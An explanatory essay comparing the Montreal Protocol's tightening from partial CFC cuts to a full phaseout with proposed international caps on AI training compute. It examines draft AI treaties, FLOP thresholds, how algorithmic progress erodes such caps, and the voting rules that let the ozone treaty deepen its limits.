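# The Montreal Protocol's tightening from partial cuts to phaseout as a model for limits on frontier AI

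## The ozone treaty and the idea of a compute limit

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a September 1987 international treaty that limits the production and consumption of industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth's surface from harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foams and solvents. The treaty originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by mid-1998. Within five years, its members had agreed that industrial countries would stop using them altogether by 1996. Every country has since joined.

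Some people who want governments to limit the most capable AI systems look to this history as a model. They usually propose limiting compute, the computing work used to train or run an AI system. They hope that a limit could start at a level governments will accept and tighten later, as the limit on CFCs did. Judging that hope requires knowing why the first ozone limits were too weak, which takes a little chemistry.

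### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. Companies used CFCs partly because they are so unreactive, but this also makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down or washes them out, so they build up there until winds carry them into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine.

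Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, the plain-language companion to the UN-sponsored scientific assessments, describe what the chlorine then does in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way before it leaves the stratosphere. A small amount of chlorine therefore does a great deal of damage. Even at its peak in 1993, the total chlorine entering the stratosphere was less than four parts per billion of air.

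The damage is far worse over Antarctica, where winter is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from inactive compounds into its reactive form. When sunlight returns in spring, ozone levels collapse over an area larger than the continent, forming the "ozone hole".

CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Salawitch and colleagues give an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, where "lifetime" means the time it takes for about 63 percent of the gas to disappear. On those figures, roughly two thirds of the CFC-12 released in 1987 is still in the air in 2026, and the atmosphere clears only one or two percent of its stock of these gases each year. Halving emissions therefore slows the build-up but may not stop it.

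When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, its negotiators had a hypothesis from 1974 that CFCs threaten ozone, and measurements showing that CFCs were accumulating in the air. They also knew about the ozone hole, which scientists had reported in 1985 and nobody had expected, but its cause was not yet settled. The laboratory, field and modelling studies that tied it to chlorine and bromine ran from 1985 to 1989, and the first of the regular international assessments came out in 1989. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), accurately describes its measures as "precautionary".

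### From a half cut to a phaseout

The treaty grew out of an earlier convention that contained no limits at all, and it reached zero in steps.

| Date | Event | What it meant for CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperation on research and observation; no limits |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cuts of 20 percent (from July 1993) and 50 percent (from July 1998) |
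| January 1989 | Entry into force | The freeze begins that July |
| 1990 | London meeting | Phaseout by 2000 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones |
| 1992 | Copenhagen meeting | Industrial countries' phaseout moves up to 1996 |
| January 1996 | Industrial countries' deadline | Permitted production and consumption end, with small exemptions |
| January 2010 | Developing countries' deadline | The same, worldwide |

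The 1987 terms also let developing countries with low consumption delay each step by ten years. They froze consumption of halons, a related family of fire-extinguishing chemicals, but did not cut it.

On its own, the half cut agreed in Montreal in 1987 would have delayed the loss of much of the ozone layer but not prevented it. Salawitch and colleagues compare projections of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere under successive versions of the treaty. With no treaty, and emissions growing by 3 percent a year, the amount rises nearly tenfold between 1980 and the mid-2050s. The 1987 terms slow that growth substantially, and the London terms slow it further, but the total keeps rising under both. The projections show a long-term fall only with the Copenhagen terms of 1992, so the treaty's reputation rests on the changes made in the five years after signing.

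The results have been good, though slow to appear. Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80 percent between 1987 and 2022. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a notice from WMO, the UN's weather agency, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if present policies hold. The size of the hole in a single year can be misleading. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), and scientists attribute this mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still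 been at their 2000 level.

### What a compute limit would limit

To train a modern AI model, a computer system processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model's outputs improve. A training run is this process from start to finish. Its arithmetic consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group changes from year to year.

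The compute in a training run is simple to estimate:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on computing resources. It could apply to the FLOP used in any one training run, or to the number of chips that a company or country may have. For example, a hypothetical training run on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days.

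Compute is easier to limit than data or methods, which developers also need but which are easy to copy and hard to see. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and anyone who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate the compute to within a modest error. Compute is also expensive. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the hardware for the run above would cost $750 million before buildings and power, so few organisations could attempt it and fewer still could hide it. The supply chain also depends on a few firms, which a regulator could ask where the chips go. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

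Compute is an input to training, not a measure of danger, and the capability that a given amount of it produces keeps changing. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone whichever factory makes it, but a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year because of algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute). Supporters of compute limits mostly accept this, but argue that compute is the best available target for limits.

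As of early October 2026, no international compute limit is in force. The European Union's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold to help decide which models carry extra duties, but developers may exceed it if they meet those duties. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, under rules it has revised several times, but they don't cap the compute used in domestic training runs.

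### The appeal of the precedent, and the charge that ozone was easy

The Montreal Protocol appeals to people who want strict limits on frontier AI because governments that would refuse a halt today might accept a mild ceiling, and the protocol seems to prove that a mild ceiling can quickly become a severe one. Its 1987 terms were also too weak to solve the ozone problem, which is the usual objection to half measures.

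The Montreal Protocol's preamble gives the parties' "ultimate objective" as the elimination of the listed substances, subject to developments in science and to technical and economic considerations. The parties had therefore agreed in 1987 where the cuts should end, though not when. The equivalent goal for compute is much less clear. Hardly anyone wants to abolish computing, and most AI chips are used for work that worries nobody. The nearest counterpart to a phaseout would be a stop to training runs above some size, and governments have not agreed on that goal.

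A blunter objection is that ozone was an easy case. In September 2024, Tom Dlal marked the treaty's 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic, by calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter disagreed, describing the treaty as "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a poor guide to harder ones, including AI, because the industry was heavily concentrated, there were very few production plants, and substitutes were very easy to adopt.

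Another reply in the thread was that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of frontier labs, all in one country, that a government could pause for a while without much difficulty. The claim about one country was an overstatement even in 2024, when Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were already training large models. The comparison is much stronger for chips, since the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML are at least as narrow as any in the CFC industry.

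The commenter wrote that the problem "turned out to be" easy, but only part of what made it easy was visible in 1987. Anyone could see then that the industry was concentrated, but not that CFCs would be easy to replace. Salawitch and colleagues describe substitutes becoming available after the signing, as the science firmed up, and DuPont, the leading American producer, was still resisting deep cuts in early 1988. The first replacements were also imperfect. Industry turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which still damage ozone, though 88 to 98 percent less than the same amount of CFC-11, so the parties later had to phase those out as well. The treaty itself may have made the problem easier, if the prospect of limits is what made alternatives worth developing.

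Even so, the charge about substitution has real force against the analogy with AI. People wanted CFCs for cold refrigerators and working spray cans, and a different gas could supply those without the chlorine. AI companies want compute for capability, which is also what worries the people who favour limits. The closest substitute for compute is a better algorithm, which would deliver the same capability and make the limit less effective. A partial answer is that most commercial uses of AI may not need a frontier model, so smaller systems could serve customers while the largest runs stayed under a ceiling. This is an empirical claim, and the companies racing to build the largest models evidently doubt it.

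Whether the Montreal Protocol is a useful model for AI depends on what made its limits tighten and whether AI has anything equivalent. The parties had a unit they could count and a voting rule that let them deepen cuts without negotiating a new treaty. Expert panels reported to them on a schedule, and producers eventually had substitutes to sell. States that stayed outside faced bans on trade in CFCs, while developing countries got extra time and, later, money. Every party had to report its production, imports and exports each year. A compute limit might have equivalents for only some of these features, and it is unclear how much the missing ones would matter. With fewer of these features, a weak first limit might also stay weak, because governments that had signed it could say they had dealt with the matter.

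## What was capped: weighted tonnes of CFCs, and operations or chips

Each year, every party to the Montreal Protocol calculates a single weighted tonnage for its CFCs, and the limits apply to that total. A ministry can work it out from factory and customs records. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent number for AI, and the proposed units, such as operations or chips, have different properties from a tonne of gas.

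### How the treaty counts CFCs

The rule is in Article 3 of the protocol. A government takes the tonnes of each substance and multiplies them by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone that a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. It then adds up the results for the group:

calculated production = sum of (tonnes produced × ozone-depleting potential)

calculated consumption = calculated production + calculated imports − calculated exports

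CFC-11 has a potential of 1 by definition, and the parties can revise the listed potentials if the scientific assessments give them reason to. "Consumption" here means the new supply that stays in the country, so a government can count it without knowing who bought a spray can. (Since 1993 a country has not been allowed to subtract its exports to states outside the treaty.)

As amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) excludes from a country's total any amount that is destroyed by an approved method, used up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals, or recycled. CFCs that a factory has converted into other chemicals won't reach the stratosphere. CFCs already inside a manufactured product don't count as imports either, so a country that buys foreign refrigerators adds nothing to its total.

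Suppose a country made and traded CFC-11 and the solvent CFC-113, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.8, in 1986. The amounts are in thousands of tonnes, and the last column is weighted by ozone-depleting potential.

| | CFC-11 | CFC-113 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 100 | 50 | 140 |
| Imported | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Exported | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Consumed | 120 | 40 | 152 |

A half cut leaves the country an allowance of 76. It could give up CFC-113 completely and reduce CFC-11 from 120 to 76, or keep all its CFC-113, which takes up 32 of the allowance, and reduce CFC-11 to 44. Both plans comply and protect the ozone layer about equally.

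People often call this kind of group limit a basket. Its advantage is that negotiators don't have to know which uses are cheapest to give up. One country may find it easy to change its spray cans and hard to change its electronics factories, and another may find the reverse. Because the limit weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, this freedom barely reduces protection of the ozone layer. But governments calculate the total separately for each group, so a country can't make up for extra halons with fewer CFCs. A party to the treaty may also transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits. This lets a company close an inefficient plant in one country and produce more at a better one elsewhere.

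The percentages in the CFC limits refer to each party's own 1986 level. The parties signed in September 1987, when the base year was already over, so no government could raise its baseline by producing more. The one exception was for countries with plants already under construction or under contract. They could add the output of those plants to their 1986 production if the plants were complete by the end of 1990 and national consumption stayed under 0.5 kilograms a person. When the parties added more chemicals in 1990, they again picked a finished year, 1989. Such baselines favor whoever used the most beforehand, because the same percentage cut leaves them with a larger allowance. That may have been one of the concessions needed to get the big producers to sign.

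### What a regulator could count in AI

There are at least three candidates, and each of them misses something.

| Unit | What a regulator would count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Operations used to train one model | The number of runs, and the compute spent on running the model afterwards |
| Chips, weighted by speed | Chips that a company or country owns or makes | What the chips are doing |
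| Total compute | All the operations done in a country in a year | Whether they went into one huge run or a million small jobs |

Most proposals would cap the number of operations (FLOP) in each training run. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Its researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate the FLOP before a run starts, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

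The Montreal Protocol caps a country's total for the year, while a limit on FLOP per run caps only the size of each run. A company may do as many permitted runs as it can afford. An equivalent ozone treaty would have limited the size of each batch of CFCs and let factories make any number of batches.

Chips can be counted in something close to weighted tonnes. Because they differ in speed, researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two, much as other gases are measured against CFC-11. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the American executive order on AI, since revoked, similarly required owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity to report them, whatever they used them for. Chips are used to run models as well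 as train them, so a limit on chips covers both.

A cap on total compute would look most like Article 3. A government could take the chips made in the country, add imports, subtract exports and weight each chip by its speed. But the freedom to choose what to cut, which made the CFC basket attractive, would work badly here. A country that had to halve its total compute would give up its least valuable computing first, so it would probably cut back on image filters and student projects and keep the largest training runs, which are the ones that worry people. The basket worked for CFCs because a weighted tonne did the same harm in every use, whereas 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run are a greater concern than the same number spread over a million small runs. That is a good reason to cap individual runs, even though the result looks less like the ozone treaty.

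### Where the drafts put the line

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the United States and China would lead. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Developers may continue training existing models with up to 10²³ additional FLOP. Any chip cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored building.

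The run limits and the chip limit support each other. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without declaration, would take about a week at full speed to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, but about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

The ban's threshold is far below the compute now used to train leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models. They argue that the limit should leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. They also expect the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and methods to improve in the meantime. They cite as precedents the Washington Naval Treaty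 of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads each.

Other writers had proposed compute caps in 2023. *Taking control* (2023) suggested a ban above a "moratorium threshold", regulation above a lower "danger threshold" and no restrictions below that, with an international body to update both thresholds. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put the idea into treaty language, with the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation from 10²¹ FLOP.

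Miotti's clause on lowering the cap is weaker than his summary of it. According to the summary, the thresholds will have to come down as algorithms improve. The article requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and has them acknowledge that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. It contains no schedule or default cut, so if a conference ended in disagreement, the cap would stay where it was while the models trained under it kept improving. A future agency would be responsible for adjusting the thresholds, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

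Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets a technical body propose new thresholds. The body's director-general can make urgent changes alone, but these lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text with the same figures, gives the decision to a majority of a fifteen-member council. None of the three treaty texts sets a yearly cut in advance.

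The drafts define a FLOP differently. Miotti defines it as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Developers can get more operations out of the same chip by using shorter numbers, so a treaty without a fixed definition would invite arguments about whether a training run had exceeded the limit.

### How long a cut lasts

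A competent committee could settle the definitions. Algorithmic progress is a harder problem because it makes a FLOP more useful every year, while the harm from a tonne of CFC-11 stays the same.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, one FLOP does the work of g^t of today's FLOP. The largest model allowed under a cap of C FLOP then has an "effective compute" of:

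effective compute = C × g^t

Now suppose governments halve the cap. The gain from better methods cancels the cut when:

(C ÷ 2) × g^t = C, so g^t = 2, and t = ln 2 ÷ ln g

If g is 3, t is 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or 0.63 years (about 7.6 months). If g is 6, t is about 4.6 months. To keep effective compute constant, governments have to divide the cap by g every year, which is a cut of 1 − 1/g. The last column below shows how long the 10²⁴ ban threshold would take to fall at that rate to 10²², the level below which Scher and colleagues say runs need no oversight.

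| Yearly gain (g) | Time to cancel a halving | Yearly cut needed to stand still | Time for the ban to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 9% | 48 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 50% | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 67% | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 83% | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 90% | 2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 98% | 1.1 years |

The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave industrial countries almost eleven years from signature to cut CFCs by half. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year for that long, it would end up below a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. I doubt such a trend would last a decade, but a schedule that slow would still be useless for AI.

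Repeated cuts eventually reach ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster inspectors need to watch also shrinks at 3x a year, until consumer computers become dangerous. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those, and that doing so would be undesirable anyway. On their figures, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes one international body with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, similarly concedes that if advanced models keep getting smaller and cheaper, it may stop being practical to find them by their compute.

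### How fast methods improve

Everything in that table depends on g, and estimates of it vary widely. The usual figure of 3x a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that figure covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The MIRI post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median of these lines gives 16x a year, and a weighted average gives 60x. The post's forecast for the next year is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought the results were roughly reasonable as a measure of the falling cost of reaching a benchmark score, but overestimated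 progress in algorithms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from a research group that tracks AI trends, collects published estimates from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author attributes the wide range to thin data, since companies often don't disclose training compute and models max out benchmarks within a few years. Some methods also falsely assume that every lab has equally good techniques at any given moment. One critic argued that correcting this could make the author's earlier estimate as much as nine times slower. The author's best guess, counting all training compute, is about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

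There are reasons to think g would be lower under a cap than it has been without one:

- Some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. Under a cap, developers could still copy the big models that already exist, but there would be no new ones to copy.
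- Some methods pay off more at larger scale. The Epoch AI piece cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.
- Researchers may need a lot of compute to discover better methods in the first place. A University of Chicago team writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

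A cap would also give companies a stronger reason to economise on compute, which would push in the opposite direction. I suspect the first effect is larger, but not by enough for a fixed cap to work. Both 80 percent intervals above start at 2x, and even at that speed the effect of halving the cap lasts only a year.

Scher and colleagues accept that better methods erode the cap, and conclude that the treaty has to restrict research into them. Their draft prohibits some work on algorithms and allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but justify them partly by the risk of sudden jumps in efficiency. On one estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The Montreal Protocol has no similar restrictions, and its parties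 wanted chemists to invent as much as possible.

A milder option would be to weight FLOP the way Article 3 weights tonnes, and cap effective compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions effective compute as a measure of these efficiency gains. But the weight would need resetting every year, and the people resetting it would disagree. A government that estimated a 3x gain would want to cut the cap by two thirds, and one that estimated 10x would want to cut it by nine tenths. Expert estimates range from 1.1x to 300x. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also revise ozone-depleting potentials, but their calculations don't depend on a number this uncertain.

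### Compute spent after training

A cap on training runs also needs a rule for where a run ends. After pre-training, developers put a model through post-training, which includes practice on difficult problems with rewards for success. They can also use more compute when running the model, by letting it work longer on each answer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that people disagree about whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or these later stages as well.

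If a cap covers only pre-training, a company can move its compute to the later stages and stay within the rules. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, and by setting the separate limit of 10²³ operations for models that predate the treaty. That limit would be about 1 percent of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ model, which may still be enough for a noticeable improvement. There is no good public data on how much a given amount of post-training compute improves a model.

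In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, the compute count for a fine-tuned model includes all the compute spent on the original model, plus the compute used to prepare the new data. The count for a distilled model includes the training of the larger model it learned from. This closes the distillation loophole in principle, but a regulator would have to know a model's whole ancestry to apply the rule.

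Aguirre also suggests a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP a second on running models, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues include no such limit in their draft. They argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling how people run models would be far more invasive. Their argument is sensible if existing models are safe at any scale of use, but weaker if companies can get dangerous results by running a permitted model for longer or running more copies of it. MIRI's researchers list this uncertainty among the limitations of FLOP thresholds.

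### A cut and a slower rise

In the ozone treaty, a freeze at the 1986 level was easy to tell from a cut below it. A compute ceiling can be above, at or below what developers already use. In 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* classed 10²⁶ FLOP as above the frontier, 10²⁵ as at it and 10²⁴ as below it.

Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is above the frontier on that scale, so when the scale was drawn up, it would have limited later growth without requiring anyone to stop existing work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fourfold to fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year and a half. A ceiling like this might be easier to agree on because no company has to give up a model or a product, but it resembles a promise to limit new CFC plants more than the 50% cut agreed in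 1987.

Because training methods improve, even a cap below a past baseline may only slow the growth of effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and methods improve 3x, effective compute grows 13.5x a year. Freezing training compute at last year's level would slow that growth to 3x a year. Halving the cap once would set effective compute back 7.6 months, after which it would again grow 3x a year. Governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep effective compute level, and faster still to reduce it as the ozone parties reduced CFCs.

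## How the limits were tightened without a new treaty

A compute cap would have to fall every year just to keep effective compute constant, so a treaty on compute would need a fast way to change its limits. The Montreal Protocol has one in Article 2, which contains both the CFC limits and the rules for changing them. The parties used those rules to turn a 50 percent cut into a phaseout without asking any parliament to ratify the new dates.

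### The limits in the 1987 text

The Ozone Secretariat is the UN office that runs the treaty's meetings and keeps its records. According to the original wording in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, each industrial country had to keep its yearly CFC consumption within a share of its 1986 level:

- 100 percent from July 1989
- 80 percent from July 1993
- 50 percent from July 1998

The limits on production were slightly looser. A producing country could exceed them by 10 percent of its 1986 output, or by 15 percent once the 50 percent cut began, to supply developing countries or to take over production from plants elsewhere. The freeze on halons began in January 1992.

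The 20 percent cut was unconditional, but the 50 percent cut would apply without another vote unless the parties decided otherwise. Such a decision needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least two-thirds of all CFC consumption. Any group with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, however many other governments wanted to drop it.

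The clause probably also made the treaty easier to sign. A government that doubted the science in 1987 could hope that the first expert assessment, due before the cut took effect, would find CFCs harmless to the ozone layer and persuade the other governments to cancel the cut.

### Adjustments and amendments

Paragraph 9 of Article 2 lets the parties change the limits on substances that the treaty already lists. These changes are called adjustments, and the 1987 procedure had four steps:

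1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the change, provided that the majority accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and six months later the change binds all of them, unless the decision sets another date.

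An adjustment to the Protocol's limits binds even the governments that voted against it, and states can't opt out or delay it by not ratifying. In the law journal article *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) describes how unusual this was. Environmental treaties normally either let states opt out of rules made by a commission or wait for each state to ratify each change.

Adding a substance to the list requires an amendment. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt one, but it takes effect only after enough states ratify it, and it binds only those that do. The table shows the difference in speed, using dates from the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). It gives the time from the end of each meeting to entry into force, to the nearest month.

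| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months | none |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

An amendment starts with few members. By July 1993, three years after the London meeting, 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). DeSombre gives the totals for September 1999, when the adjustments bound all 170 parties to the protocol, but only 136 had joined the London Amendment, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment and 24 the Montreal Amendment of 1997.

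The London Amendment also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The 1987 rule gave weight to the countries that used the most CFCs, which were mostly industrial. The new rule, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), dropped the consumption test. It is still in force and requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries with later deadlines and a majority of all other parties. Neither group can therefore impose cuts on the other, and a large consumer has no more votes than a small one. DeSombre notes that the rule made decisions possible without the consent of some important countries.

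### Three schedules for CFCs

The parties replaced the CFC schedule at London in 1990 and again at Copenhagen in 1992. Each percentage below is a share of an industrial country's 1986 consumption, and a dash means the schedule had no such step.

| Limit | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
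| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |
| Total permitted, July 1989 to December 2005 | 11.75 years' worth | 6.95 years' worth | 5 years' worth |

The last row gives the total a country could have consumed by using its whole allowance, measured in years of consumption at the 1986 rate. Under the 1987 text, for example, the total covers 4 years at 100 percent, 5 years at 80 percent and 7.5 years at 50 percent. It would have kept growing by half a year's worth every year after 2005, while the other two totals stop growing.

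The London schedule was temporarily looser than the original. It dropped the 20 percent cut due in July 1993, so the limit stayed at the 1986 level until the end of 1994 and then fell quickly. Governments seem to have given up a small early cut in exchange for a definite end date. The London text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), also committed the parties to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, and they accelerated it at Copenhagen.

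In Copenhagen, the parties brought the CFC end date forward by four years but added an exception that let them permit uses they agreed were essential. They tightened the halon limits even faster, replacing a freeze with a phaseout by 2000 in London, then moving that deadline to January 1994 in Copenhagen, with the same exception.

### Later rounds, and gases that were not on the list

The parties kept using the adjustment procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The 1995 round set a 2010 phaseout date in industrial countries for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil. The 1997 round moved that date to 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also covers later rounds.

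Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the imperfect first replacements for CFCs, took longer to phase out. The Copenhagen Amendment added them to the list of controlled substances in 1992. In 1995, the parties gave developing countries until 2016 to freeze consumption and until 2040 to end it. In September 2007, they moved the freeze to 2013 and the phaseout to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing existing equipment.

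Industry replaced many of these gases in turn with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because HFCs were not on the treaty's list, the parties could not limit them by adjustment and had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It requires industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut them by 80 percent by 2045, but it does not require a phaseout. Like any amendment, it binds only the states that ratify it, and the United States did not ratify until 2022. Once a state has joined, the parties can tighten its HFC limits by adjustment. They can also use adjustments to revise the global warming potentials that the treaty uses to weight HFCs, as the current version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* provides.

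A compute treaty would have a similar boundary between changing a limit and changing what it covers. Lowering a ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would be like an adjustment. Extending the ceiling to the compute used to run models would be like an amendment, which a reluctant country could decline to ratify. The ozone negotiators had little reason to list HFCs in 1987, but AI negotiators already know that compute can move from pre-training to later stages. They could therefore list every stage from the start, even if some of the first limits were too high to restrict anyone.

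### Why the rules favoured tightening, and how a state could leave

The voting rules of 1987 made it easier to deepen the cuts than to cancel the last scheduled one, which would complete the 50 percent reduction. Both decisions needed a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. For deeper cuts, that majority also had to account for at least half of consumption, while for cancellation it had to account for at least two-thirds. Countries with 40 percent of consumption therefore had a large enough share to prevent the cancellation but not to block a deeper cut.

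Other provisions worked in the same direction:

- A state could not join with reservations, meaning exceptions for itself.
- A state that joined late immediately took on the limits that already applied to the others, apart from the extra time for developing countries.
- Starting in 1990, the parties had to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels.
- Any party could set stricter limits at home without waiting for the rest.

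The option of a binding vote may have mattered most when nobody used it, because a government that expects to lose a vote has reason to bargain over the details of a cut and little reason to hold out against it. It would have much more power to delay if it could simply decline to ratify the cut.

But paragraph 9 does not require adjustments to be cuts. The parties could have used the same procedure to raise a limit, and at London they loosened the schedule slightly by dropping the 1993 step, even as they tightened it overall. The rules let governments move quickly once most of them agreed on a direction. For ozone, new evidence and new substitutes kept pushing them towards stricter limits. If governments feared falling behind in an AI race, they could use a similar two-thirds vote to raise a compute cap just as quickly.

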